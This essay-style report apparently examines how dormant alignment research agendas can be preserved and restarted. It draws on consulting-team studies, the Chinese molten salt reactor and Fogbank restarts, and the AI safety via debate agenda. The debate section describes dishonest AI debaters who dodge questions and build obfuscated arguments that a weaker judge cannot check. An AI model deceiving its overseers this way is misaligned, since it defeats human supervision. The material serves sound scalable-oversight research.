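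The maintainer of an alignment list can keep the vague question at the top of the page, put several checkable versions under it, and note what each one leaves out. When somebody solves one version, the maintainer can mark it solved and leave the main question open. Deciding whether the main question has become easier still takes judgement, which researchers mostly learn from mentors. The original group can help by writing down, before it disperses, which apparent solutions it would reject and why.

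## What documents and advisers each contribute: 182 consulting teams

A research group that is closing can write down some of its judgement, and its members can promise to answer questions later. Documents cost less to keep than people, so a funder needs to know what a successor loses by having only documents. *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits* (Haas and Hansen, 2007) measured both kinds of help in the same projects, whereas most earlier studies had looked at one or the other. It studied consultants bidding for contracts, not researchers. The documents held codified knowledge, which a reader can use without contacting the author. The advice was person-to-person transfer, in which advisers pass on know-how through conversation, supervision or joint work.

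### How the survey worked

The firm had more than 10,000 consultants in over 100 American offices. For each bid it formed a team that spent one to three months on a proposal and then broke up. The team searched the firm's databases for market data, software code and earlier analyses, and asked colleagues outside the team for advice. Team leaders saw documents and advice as substitutes, and expected good documents to reduce the need for experts' time, which cost more. Senior staff gave the researchers access partly because they wanted proof that their large investment in databases was paying off.

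Haas and Hansen drew a random sample of 259 from 812 recent bids and sent each team's leader a 40-minute survey. About three quarters replied, which left 182 bids with complete answers. On seven-point scales, the leaders rated the quality of the documents, how much rework the documents needed, and the advisers' relevant experience and effort. Later in the survey they rated three outcomes: whether existing knowledge had saved the team much time, whether the proposal was among the best they had seen in the firm, and whether the team had shown the client what the firm was especially good at.

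The researchers then used regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one input while the others stay fixed. They adjusted for the size of the contract, the novelty of the proposal, the leader's experience, and the number of documents and amount of advice used. They also adjusted for the leader's general satisfaction with the firm's knowledge programmes, to account for people who gave everything high marks.

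### Time from documents, quality from advice

The table gives the estimated change in each outcome, in points, for one extra point on each input. "Unclear" marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| One extra point of | Time saved | Quality of proposal | Competence shown to client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document quality | +0.36 | +0.08 (unclear) | +0.16 (unclear) |
| Document rework | −0.40 | +0.01 (unclear) | +0.05 (unclear) |
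| Adviser experience | −0.01 (unclear) | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Adviser's lack of effort | −0.14 (unclear) | −0.17 (weak evidence) | +0.05 (unclear) |

Better documents saved time, and more experienced advisers went with better proposals. Documents may also have improved proposals indirectly, because each point of time saved went with 0.15 more points of proposal quality. One extra point of document quality saved 0.36 points of time, which corresponds to about 0.05 points of proposal quality (0.36 × 0.15). One extra point of adviser experience went with a gain more than three times as large.

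Haas told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that the findings challenge the common belief among managers that a database can replace personal advice. The evidence is firmer for time than for quality. The direct estimate for documents and quality is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so a 95 per cent range runs from about −0.16 to 0.32, which includes the 0.18 for adviser experience. Documents showed no clear benefit to quality in the survey, but a benefit as large as that from advisers remains possible.

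### Rework and reluctant advisers

Both kinds of help took effort to use. A team could paste an analysis of the client's competitors into its proposal almost unchanged, but had to rewrite much of a document about possible strategies to suit the new client. According to the estimates, a document that was one point better but needed one point more rework saved no time. Haas and Hansen also checked whether a little rework might be worthwhile and found no evidence that it was.

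Rework is likely to be a bigger problem for a dormant agenda, whose code and vocabulary go out of date.

The difficulty with advisers was getting them to help properly. Some travelled to meet the team or the client, while others kept their expertise to themselves or had no time. The estimates suggest that a one-point drop in effort cancelled a one-point gain in experience, though the evidence on effort is weaker. The average team received about 130 hours of outside help, or more than three working weeks, which is far more than a former researcher gives by answering two emails.

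### When extra knowledge lost the bid

The team leaders' ratings have a weakness, since the same person judged both the help and the result. *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (Haas and Hansen, 2005) had already measured the same 182 bids more objectively, by whether the client signed a letter of intent. The firm won 67 of the 80 bids in which it had no rival, so the main analysis covered the 102 competitive bids, of which it won 45. Complete data existed for 96 of the 102.

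This time they measured how much knowledge a team used, not how good it was. Teams that used more documents were less likely to win, and advice made no clear difference on average. The results depended heavily on the team's experience with that kind of task (E) and its number of rivals (C), both measured in standard deviations from the average. The effects of using one standard deviation more of each kind of knowledge were

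advice: 1.08 − 1.78E + 1.36C

documents: −3.71 − 1.35E − 3.22C

A positive total means that more of that knowledge raised the chance of winning. For an inexperienced team (E = −1.5) with a single rival (C ≈ −0.95), the totals are about 2.5 for advice and 1.4 for documents, so both helped. For an experienced team (E = 1.5) in the same position, they are about −2.9 and −2.7. With an average number of rivals, advice stopped helping at about E = 0.6, somewhat above average experience. (The paper's text puts this point below the average, which doesn't follow from its own coefficients.)

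Haas and Hansen attribute this mainly to the time spent searching. Experienced teams learned little from the search and had less time left for the proposal. Teams that relied on documents also risked sending the client a proposal that looked like the firm's past work or a rival's bid. Teams may have kept searching anyway because the firm counted use of its knowledge resources in performance reviews.

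The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. The full model has 18 explanatory variables for 96 bids, and the estimate for documents went from −1.40 to −3.71 as the researchers added variables. Teams already struggling may also have consulted more documents. The results are still encouraging for newcomers to a dormant agenda, who have little experience of it and probably few rivals. They also suggest that researchers who already know the field should be more selective about how much of an archive they read before starting.

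### From sales bids to research

A sales proposal takes weeks, while restarting a research agenda may take years. Saving a month matters a great deal to a team with a three-month deadline, but to a group with two years of funding it matters less than choosing the right problem. An experienced adviser is more likely than a document to help with that choice.

The consultants could also count on having advisers, because everyone worked for the same firm and team leaders had to report for the annual reviews who had helped them. Former members of an alignment team have other jobs and no such incentive, so a funder who wants their help in five years should probably agree now to pay for it. Because every team could ask colleagues, the survey can't show what documents achieve when all the experts have gone. Restarts that relied on archives, including two nuclear programmes, are a better test of that.

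Quality is harder to compare. A team leader might think better of a proposal because a respected partner had worked on it. The client's decision to sign doesn't depend on the leader's opinion, but it shows that the team was persuasive, and a persuasive research result can be wrong. Edward Raff's attempts to reimplement papers are closer to the problem of reviving a research agenda. He had more success when the papers' authors helped, although authors who reply may also have written clearer papers.

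Successors need time to use what they are given. Research on 96 teams in a financial institution, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that teams could benefit more from outside knowledge when they had spare time, work experience and freedom to make their own decisions. Hurried teams may skim documents or ask only the colleagues who answer quickly. The finding on experience needn't conflict with the lost bids, because general work experience can help people interpret advice even when they know too little about the task to do without it.

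### Codification or personal contact

In *What's Your Strategy for Managing Knowledge?* (1999), Hansen, Nohria and Tierney had advised companies to make either codification or personal contact their main strategy and use the other in support. *Knowledge strategy in organizations*, which assessed this advice in four organisations, describes the recommended mix as 80/20.

Their example of codification was the consulting firm Ernst & Young. One of its partners, Randall Love, was bidding to install a planning system for a manufacturer in an industry where he had never run such a project. He reused presentations and savings estimates from the firm's database and closed the sale in two months instead of the usual four to six. To maintain the database, the firm had 250 people at a central office and someone in each of more than 40 practice areas codifying and storing documents.

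Bain, another consulting firm, relied on personal contact. Marcia Blenko, a partner in London, had to devise a growth strategy for a British financial institution. She found nine partners and several managers who had worked on similar problems, and her team consulted experts regularly for four months. Bain had a document system too, but its consultants used it to learn the basics of a subject and find out whom to call.

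Hansen and colleagues argued that the choice between documents and personal contact depends on how often people can reuse an answer. Access Health, a medical call centre, used each of its first 300 symptom-checking procedures about 8,000 times a year, which easily justified the cost of writing them. Personal contact suits unusual problems, for which clients will pay much more. KMWorld's *Don't fall for that false dichotomy! Codification vs. personalization* (2001) rejected the choice as false. The later survey partly supports that objection, because a team that needs both speed and quality would benefit from both kinds of help.

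Neither strategy fits a dormant agenda well, because perhaps only one group will ever reuse its documents and nobody is paying its experts to return calls. But Bain's use of documents as a directory of experts would take little effort to copy. The group shutting down the agenda could list, next to each method or result, the person who knows most about it and a contact address that will still work after that person changes jobs.

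### Whether tacit knowledge can be written down

People often call know-how tacit when those who have it can't easily put it into words. At Hewlett-Packard, executives considered writing up what one team had learned from building a Windows interface for an oscilloscope, so that other divisions could use it cheaply. They decided the knowledge was too rich and subtle for a report.

*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that much of the know-how called tacit is only uncodified, because writing it down costs money and nobody has had enough reason to pay. Hewlett-Packard's executives were also thinking partly about cost, since they expected to have to write answers to a great many questions. Google DeepMind's warning about the reconstruction score for sparse autoencoders also supports the paper's argument, because the lesson took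 about a year to learn but fits in a paragraph.

Others, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, reply that some know-how cannot be written down, however much effort goes into it, and that people acquire it only through imitation and experience. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* also reports Paul Duguid's argument that a reader needs a codebook to understand a message. Writing out the codebook helps only a reader who knows how to use it. In the autoencoder case, a newcomer can learn from the paragraph to distrust one score but may not recognise the next misleading one.

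A closing group could get some idea of how much of its know-how can be written down, and how much needs an adviser, by giving its notes to a newcomer and listing the questions that follow. If a researcher can answer a question in a few sentences, those sentences belong in the notes. If the researcher has to work through several cases with the newcomer, more writing will probably help much less.

### How Feynman diagrams spread

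In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser treats theoretical physics as skilled work that people have to learn, so documents may not be enough even in a field that needs so little equipment. He objects to the picture of theory as pure thought, which he illustrates with George Gamow's joke that nobody could tell whether Gamow was working or lying on a couch with his eyes closed.

His main example is a set of small line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced soon after the Second World War. They simplify long calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. In *Drawing Theories Apart*, Kaiser (2005) uses archives, interviews and more than 500 scientific articles from the period to trace how young physicists learned to use the drawings.

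Few listeners understood Feynman when he first explained the rules for his diagrams, according to a Physics Today review of the book *Drawing Theories Apart*. Knowledge of the diagrams then passed from teachers to students and among young researchers who moved between departments. Many physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton welcomed them, although its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had doubts at first. Freeman Dyson was central to their spread and connected Feynman's method with Julian Schwinger's.

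This history is good evidence that personal contact can spread a difficult method quickly, even in a mathematical field. It is weaker evidence that documents would have failed, because Feynman was slow to publish and physicists had little to read at first. The people who visited Princeton may also have been the most interested in the problem. An alignment group that publishes its methods in full before closing would give its successors a better start than Feynman's first readers had.

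Physicists who took up Feynman's diagrams also changed them and added their own interpretations, so personal contact did not preserve his method exactly. That is an advantage for a restart, because a successor who could only repeat Feynman's calculations would not be able to extend the work.

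## Two nuclear programmes restarted from records: molten salt reactors and Fogbank

Young physicists learning Feynman's diagrams could often find someone who already used them, but two groups of nuclear engineers had much less help of that kind. In 2011 a Chinese team set out to build a molten salt reactor, a type nobody had run since 1969. In 2000 an American team set out to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material, about a decade after production had stopped. Both teams started from old records and eventually succeeded, though the Americans first had to discover something about Fogbank that its original makers had never known.

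### What Oak Ridge built and wrote down

Most nuclear reactors use solid fuel. A liquid-fuel molten salt reactor instead uses uranium dissolved in hot liquid salt, which also carries heat out of the core. Engineers don't have to manufacture fuel rods and can add fuel while the reactor is running, but they need pipes and pumps that can survive years of contact with the hot, corrosive, radioactive salt.

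Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built the first molten salt reactor as part of a 1950s project to power aircraft, according to oEnergetice.cz's *Liquid-fuel reactor produces uranium-233 from thorium for first time*. Its later Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment ran from 1965 to 1969 and produced between 7 and 8 megawatts of heat. The laboratory hoped to follow it with a larger reactor that would make its own fuel from thorium. The US government preferred a rival design cooled by liquid sodium, and the molten salt programme ended in the 1970s.

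Oak Ridge's engineers left detailed progress reports on the reactor's chemistry, metals, pumps and operation, including what went wrong. The reports describe shallow cracks, found after the shutdown, in the alloy that had held the salt. They also cover the probable cause, tellurium, an element that forms when uranium splits, and the changes to the alloy and the salt that reduced the damage in tests. In the 2000s Kirk Sorensen, then an engineer at NASA, obtained scans of many of the reports and put them on a public website.

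### The Chinese reactor

The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched its thorium reactor programme in 2011, according to China Daily's *China becomes first to transmute thorium into uranium for nuclear fission*. The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics (SINAP), one of the academy's institutes, leads the work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Xu Hongjie's team there developed the technology from declassified American research. The encyclopedia article *TMSR (Chinese reactor project)* describes the liquid-fuel design as directly based on the Oak Ridge experiment.

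The reactor, TMSR-LF1, produces 2 megawatts of heat, less than a third of the Oak Ridge reactor's output. According to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*, construction began in September 2018 and the reactor received its operating licence in June 2023. China Daily has construction starting in 2020, perhaps because it counts from a later stage of the work. The reactor first reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, on 11 October 2023. It reached full power on 17 June 2024, according to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2025), who cites a webinar from an international reactor forum.

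In October 2024 the engineers added thorium to the salt. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction by itself, but it can turn into a form of uranium that does:

²³²Th + n → ²³³Th → ²³³Pa → ²³³U

Thorium-232 absorbs a neutron and becomes thorium-233, which soon decays into protactinium-233. That in turn decays into uranium-233, with a half-life of about 27 days. According to the encyclopedia article *TMSR LF1*, the engineers ran the reactor at full power for ten days with thorium in the salt and detected protactinium-233, which is good evidence that the conversion to uranium-233 had started.

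The amounts were small, however. The reactor's conversion ratio is about 0.1, according to World Nuclear News, which means it makes roughly one new atom of usable fuel for every ten it consumes. It would need a ratio of at least 1 to replace all its fuel. But Oak Ridge never put thorium in the fuel of its own experiment, although it did run that reactor on uranium-233 made elsewhere. The Chinese team therefore met the last part of the standard of reading, running and extending old work.

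### How much the team depended on documents

The Chinese engineers could talk to people at the Oak Ridge laboratory who worked with molten salts, so it is an exaggeration to call this a revival from documents alone, as people often do. Few of the original engineers can have been available, since anyone who was 30 when the original reactor there started was 76 by 2011. But in that year the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the US Department of Energy agreed to cooperate on nuclear research, and SINAP later signed a research agreement with Oak Ridge. The joint work was mainly about reactors that use molten salt only as a coolant, so it can't account for the whole liquid-fuel design.

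*TMSR (Chinese reactor project)* describes a separate test facility, SF0, with two loops of hot salt, which was partly a way to gain experience of operating with molten salt. Engineers can read in a report the temperature at which a pump ran, but if they have never worked with that kind of pump, they still need time to learn how to run it.

The restart was a national programme involving nearly 100 Chinese research institutes, universities and companies, according to China Daily. SINAP told Power Magazine that more than 90 per cent of the supply chain was domestic, so Chinese companies had to learn to make most of the parts. The programme took about 12 years from launch to its first chain reaction. Oak Ridge had gone from the start of design to a running reactor in about five years, though it had its aircraft work to build on and probably faced simpler safety rules.

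The reports therefore didn't make the restart quick. Nobody has measured what they saved, but they probably helped most in deciding what to build, because they gave the Chinese team a design that had already run for years and a list of the problems that had come up. If the team had started from theory, it would have had to choose among many possible salts, metals and layouts, and might have spent years on a poor choice.

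### Why Fogbank production stopped

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by the US Navy's Trident missiles. Its composition and purpose are secret. Workers made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The government decided in the early 1990s to stop production and dismantle the facility, before anyone had planned to extend the W76's life.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later investigated the programme's delays. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who had experience making Fogbank had retired or left. The only remaining facility was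 a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

The NNSA disputed part of this. In a Q&A included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said rebuilding a complex production line was bound to be difficult and the retirements had made it harder.

The NNSA had an obvious interest in denying that it had forgotten how to make part of a nuclear weapon, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Its engineers still had a recipe, in the sense that they had enough records to reconstruct the steps. They didn't know how to make it work in a new building.

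### Why the new material failed

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the engineers rebuilt the process from historical records and installed it in a new facility that met modern health and safety rules. The material they made was purer than the original, but it didn't work as it should. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes parts of the article.

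The new team ran into production failures like some that the original scientists had noted, and found that the material contained too little of an impurity. The old purification step had left some of it behind, which subtly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. Nobody in the original programme had realised this, so nobody had recorded how much of the impurity was needed or checked that it was there. The modern purification step removed more of it and so spoiled the final product.

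Once the team understood the problem, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it deliberately and monitored the amount. The NNSA recertified the process in 2008 and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Because the new team couldn't rely on getting the right result by accident, as the original makers had, they also came to understand the process better.

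### What the delay cost

The NNSA had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks from the beginning. It sensibly planned to build the new facility early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process during construction, and develop a substitute material that was easier to make. GAO found that it did none of these properly.

The new facility was due to start in March 2005 but opened about a year late. It was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other weapons. The NNSA paid for some more pilot work in 2004, but engineers still did less of it than planned. They learned from the 2004 work that certain techniques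 greatly affected the quality of the product.

The NNSA had dropped the substitute material in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Computer models weren't yet good enough to establish that the substitute would behave the same way. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had been part of successful nuclear tests, and the United States had stopped testing in 1992.

In March 2007 engineers found problems in the final batches. The NNSA made Fogbank an urgent priority for its laboratories and factories, but still missed its September deadline. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

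| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby | $24 million |

The sometimes-quoted total of $92 million counts the substitute material twice. Less than a third of the extra money was spent on making Fogbank work. The largest share was spent on keeping the Texas plant ready to assemble warheads, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. Restarting an alignment agenda could become more expensive in the same way if a funder hired a full team before anyone had reproduced the old results.

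Two groups questioned how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as evidence that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the NNSA only needed to give the work some emphasis. Both groups were responding to people who used Fogbank as an argument for new warheads or new facilities, so they had a reason to play down the loss.

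I think the first group is mostly right. GAO noted that the delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the delay in the whole programme. With the full two years of practice, engineers might have found the impurity before it caused any delay. The second claim is harder to accept, because the NNSA did make Fogbank an urgent priority in 2007 and still failed to solve the problem in time. Its engineers lacked knowledge they could get only through research, and bad planning left them too little time for it.

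### Where the two restarts differed

| | Molten salt reactor | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the restart | About 42 years after Oak Ridge's reactor closed | About a decade |
| Surviving records | Detailed reports that explained many failures | Few records, but enough to rebuild the steps |
| What the original makers understood | They had studied the main problems, such as cracking | They didn't know that the impurity mattered |
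| What counted as success | A working reactor, which could differ from the old one | A material that behaved like the old one |
| Research during the restart | A long programme with its own test facilities | Pilot work that stopped when money ran short |
| Time to a working result | About 12 years | About eight years |

Fogbank had the shorter gap, so the age of the records can't explain its difficulties. The contents of the records are a better explanation. The Oak Ridge reports described how the reactor worked and why its engineers had made many of their choices. If Chinese engineers wanted to change an alloy, they could look up what it was supposed to withstand. The engineers who rebuilt the Fogbank process could follow its steps, but they had no record that a cleaner material would be worse.

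Even perfect records would not have fully preserved the Fogbank process, because its makers could not record a reason they did not know. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics laboratories when he studied how a new type of laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that had developed it. Other laboratories could not make the laser work from written instructions, and succeeded only after visits or close contact with people who already had one. Its designers could not specify exactly what they were doing right. MacKenzie (1995) cites researchers who argue that such unwritten skill is vital to science and technology generally.

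Personal contact can pass on a habit that works even when nobody can explain it. Fogbank's old staff might have recognised the failure sooner, since they had seen similar ones, but they would still have removed the impurity if they had moved to the new building and used the new purification step. Keeping experienced people through a gap has other advantages, but it doesn't guarantee that they know why their method works.

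China's engineers also had more freedom than the NNSA to depart from the original. They could build a smaller reactor and make different choices wherever they had good reason. The NNSA had to match a material from the 1980s and could not run a nuclear test to check a substitute. Most alignment restarts would be closer to the Chinese case, because a successor usually wants new results more than an exact copy of the old ones. Reproducing an old result first is still a useful check that the successor has understood the method.

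The Chinese programme also paid for research from the beginning, while the NNSA's plans left too little room for it. The agency's own review of an earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had already concluded that people who reason "we did it before so we can do it again" are frequently mistaken. A funder who has paid for good records may budget for a restart as if it only involved copying earlier work. Both teams had to do new research to get a working result, and an alignment team restarting in five years would probably have to as well, on models that did not exist when the original group closed.

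These two cases can help identify which kinds of missing information cause trouble, but they can't establish how often such restarts succeed. Each restart had a government willing to fund it through years of problems, and people rarely write about small teams that tried to restart a programme and gave up.

### Failed attempts

A note that "method B failed" is only slightly better than nothing. The successor needs to know what the group tried, with which settings, how it failed and how much effort went into it. Suppose a team spends one afternoon training a classifier to detect deception from 200 examples and gets poor results. Someone with 20,000 examples should try again. If the team had spent four months on it with plenty of data, a successor would need a new idea to justify repeating the work.

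The note should also give the group's best guess about the cause and say what would make the attempt worth repeating. Oak Ridge's work on cracking was valuable because it pointed to tellurium, so a successor could look for an alloy or a salt chemistry that resisted tellurium's effects. A successor who knew only that the alloy had cracked might have abandoned it.

### Reasons for choices

Every experiment involves choices that look arbitrary to an outsider, such as which layer of a model to study or which prompts to leave out. Some of these matter a great deal and others are accidents. A group that is closing down can separate them with little effort by marking each important setting as "tested", "borrowed" or "never varied". Tested settings should be listed with the alternatives and their results, and borrowed ones with the earlier work they came from. "Never varied" means that nobody knows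 whether the setting matters.

Reasons also help a successor decide what to drop. GAO's investigation covered the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, which the NNSA tested against conditions the military had set in the 1960s. A plastic part failed in some of the tests, and the agency's unsuccessful attempt to develop a replacement added $11 million to the cost. The military no longer used the bomb in those conditions, but it took two years to notify the NNSA and another two to change the requirement formally, after which the original plastic was acceptable. If the reason for the requirement had been recorded with it, somebody could have asked much earlier whether that reason still applied.

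Old alignment work will contain many requirements like this. A group may have used a small model because it had only one GPU, or avoided a method because it was too slow in 2024. Later researchers will probably have faster computers and better models, and they should not have to guess whether a limit was scientific or only financial.

### Unexplained regularities

Researchers tend to leave unexplained regularities, things that keep happening for no known reason, out of papers because they look untidy or because nobody has had time to investigate them. They are still worth recording because the unknown cause may matter a great deal to someone who changes the method. The original Fogbank scientists had noted production failures, and their successors ran into similar ones.

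The closest thing to Fogbank's impurity in machine learning is probably messy training data. Suppose a team trains a tool on web text in which many documents appear several times. Five years later, a successor collects the same kind of text with a better program that removes the duplicates. Trained on this text, the tool finds far fewer interpretable features, although the new data looks better by every usual measure. The team didn't mention duplicates in the original paper because nobody had thought about them.

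A log with entries like these, all invented, would give a successor somewhere to start looking:

| Kind of entry | What the group might write |
|---|---|
| Failed attempt | "Trained on layer 20 for three weeks, with four learning rates. Features were mostly noise. We suspect too little data and would retry with ten times as much." |
| Reason for a choice | "We use layer 12 because it scored best of the six we tested. The batch size is borrowed from an earlier project and we never varied it." |
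| Unexplained regularity | "About one run in five collapses after the first hour. It has never happened on the older copy of the dataset. We don't know why." |

People are most likely to remember such details while the work is going on, so a dated log is better than a report written in the last week. If a group kept no log, interviews can recover part of the missing information. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory now records interviews on video to preserve technical knowledge that might otherwise disappear. In its introduction to a 2026 issue of its magazine, the laboratory also stressed mentorship, for the lessons that manuals and databases don't contain. But experts can only tell an interviewer what they know, so an interview with Fogbank's makers in 1989 would probably not have uncovered the impurity.

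### Finding what nobody thought to record

A group can guard against some of these unknown dependencies by keeping the original materials as well as a description of them, because a description contains only what its author thought was important. For an alignment project, this means keeping the training data exactly as the program read it and the raw logs of failed runs. If the successor in the example above had the original data file, they could train on both versions, see that the old one worked, and look for the difference.

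Before it closes, the group can also deliberately vary its own process by running an experiment once as originally done, then once more for each choice, changing only that choice. An experiment with 12 choices would take 13 runs, which a team could often do on a small model in a few days. If the result disappears when they clean the data or change the layer, that dependence belongs in the notes, and they still have time to investigate why.

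This won't catch two changes that are harmless separately but damaging together, and testing every pair of 12 choices would take another 66 runs. The team also can't vary something it hasn't noticed. A newcomer who rebuilds the experiment from the notes, with freshly collected data and a different machine, will change many such things without meaning to. If their result differs from the original, the people who built the experiment are still there to help find out why.

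## University and government posts: the case of AI safety via debate

Three researchers at OpenAI proposed AI safety via debate, an alignment agenda, in 2018. All three have since left the company, but people at universities, other laboratories and a government institute took up the agenda, and it has avoided the long gap in work that the Chinese reactor team and the makers of Fogbank faced. This case gives some idea of what a funder can expect from an academic foothold, meaning a university post, line of students or course that keeps an agenda in use without depending on its original funder.

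### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Debate is one proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. If people reward a system for answers that look right to them, it may learn to be convincing instead of correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having two systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other and are rewarded only for winning.

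The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to find the best objection to the other's last point.

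Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then considered which problems this judge could settle with increasing help from debaters who play perfectly.

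| Help for the judge | What decides the answer | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge's own calculation | P |
| One statement | Whether any statement would convince the judge | NP |
| A statement and a reply | Whether any statement would convince the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question's length | Whether the first debater can always win | PSPACE |

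PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion (2³⁰). The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

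The proof of the general result is two sentences long because it relies mostly on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation. This reliance on textbook material later helped the agenda survive, since universities teach the material to computer science students every year, whether or not anyone is funding alignment research.

The 2018 paper reported one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and with random pixels it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image, and it won 88.9 per cent of them. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won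 85.2 per cent of the images. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment was easier to keep honest than a debate in words, where a debater can lie about almost anything.

### Human debaters at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists Irving among the main researchers, so two of the original three authors were still working on debate. At this stage, the agenda depended as much on the people working on it as on the original paper.

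The team first planned to show transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines, one of which was their accuracy before reading anything. It dropped this plan when even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate often got the answer wrong. It decided a small statistical advantage was not enough and set a target of more than 90 per cent correct with at most ten minutes' reading. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts.

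Dishonest debaters dodged questions and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team responded with stricter rules, including cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument developed after that point, so a dishonest debater has trouble keeping its answers consistent.

The rules didn't solve a deeper problem that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is false, but a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that has prime factors nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that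 at least one of the claims is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims, almost every step the judge checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice, but they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that debate might work only for arguments that were small compared with the computing used in training, or that could survive a few errors. They had no solution, but they described the failure precisely enough for theorists to work on it years later.

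Other researchers had also begun to build on the 2018 paper. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled debate mathematically and cited an earlier project that had used debate to train an image classifier. In April 2021, Filan (2021) interviewed Elizabeth Barnes about debate for his podcast, while she was still at OpenAI.

### New York University and a reusable dataset

Researchers at New York University (NYU) ran the next important human experiment using QuALITY, a public set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts, with answers that other people had already checked. The OpenAI team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but chose physics because it wanted judges to face unfamiliar concepts. The first short debates using QuALITY, in 2022, didn't make judges more accurate, according to the history in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans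 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

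The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy about four months after it started collecting debates. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate did no better than consultancy, though this is weak evidence about today's models.

The agenda continued here through a dataset and a researcher. At least four later projects used the dataset, QuALITY, and Michael and colleagues released their debates and the code for their website. The senior researcher, Samuel Bowman, worked at both NYU and Anthropic. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described debate as his main agenda in this area and as a "fork" of older ideas, especially those in the 2018 paper. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei had co-founded, was working on its own version of debate, which trained the judge and debaters together and allowed a debate to end undecided (*Anthropic Fall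 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

Results in 2024 were mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text being debated. But Kenton and colleagues found that judges who could see everything the debaters saw often did just as well by answering directly.

### Debate as a problem in complexity theory

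Unlike the experiments, a theorem about debate could interest people who had no view about AI safety, because complexity theorists have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover.

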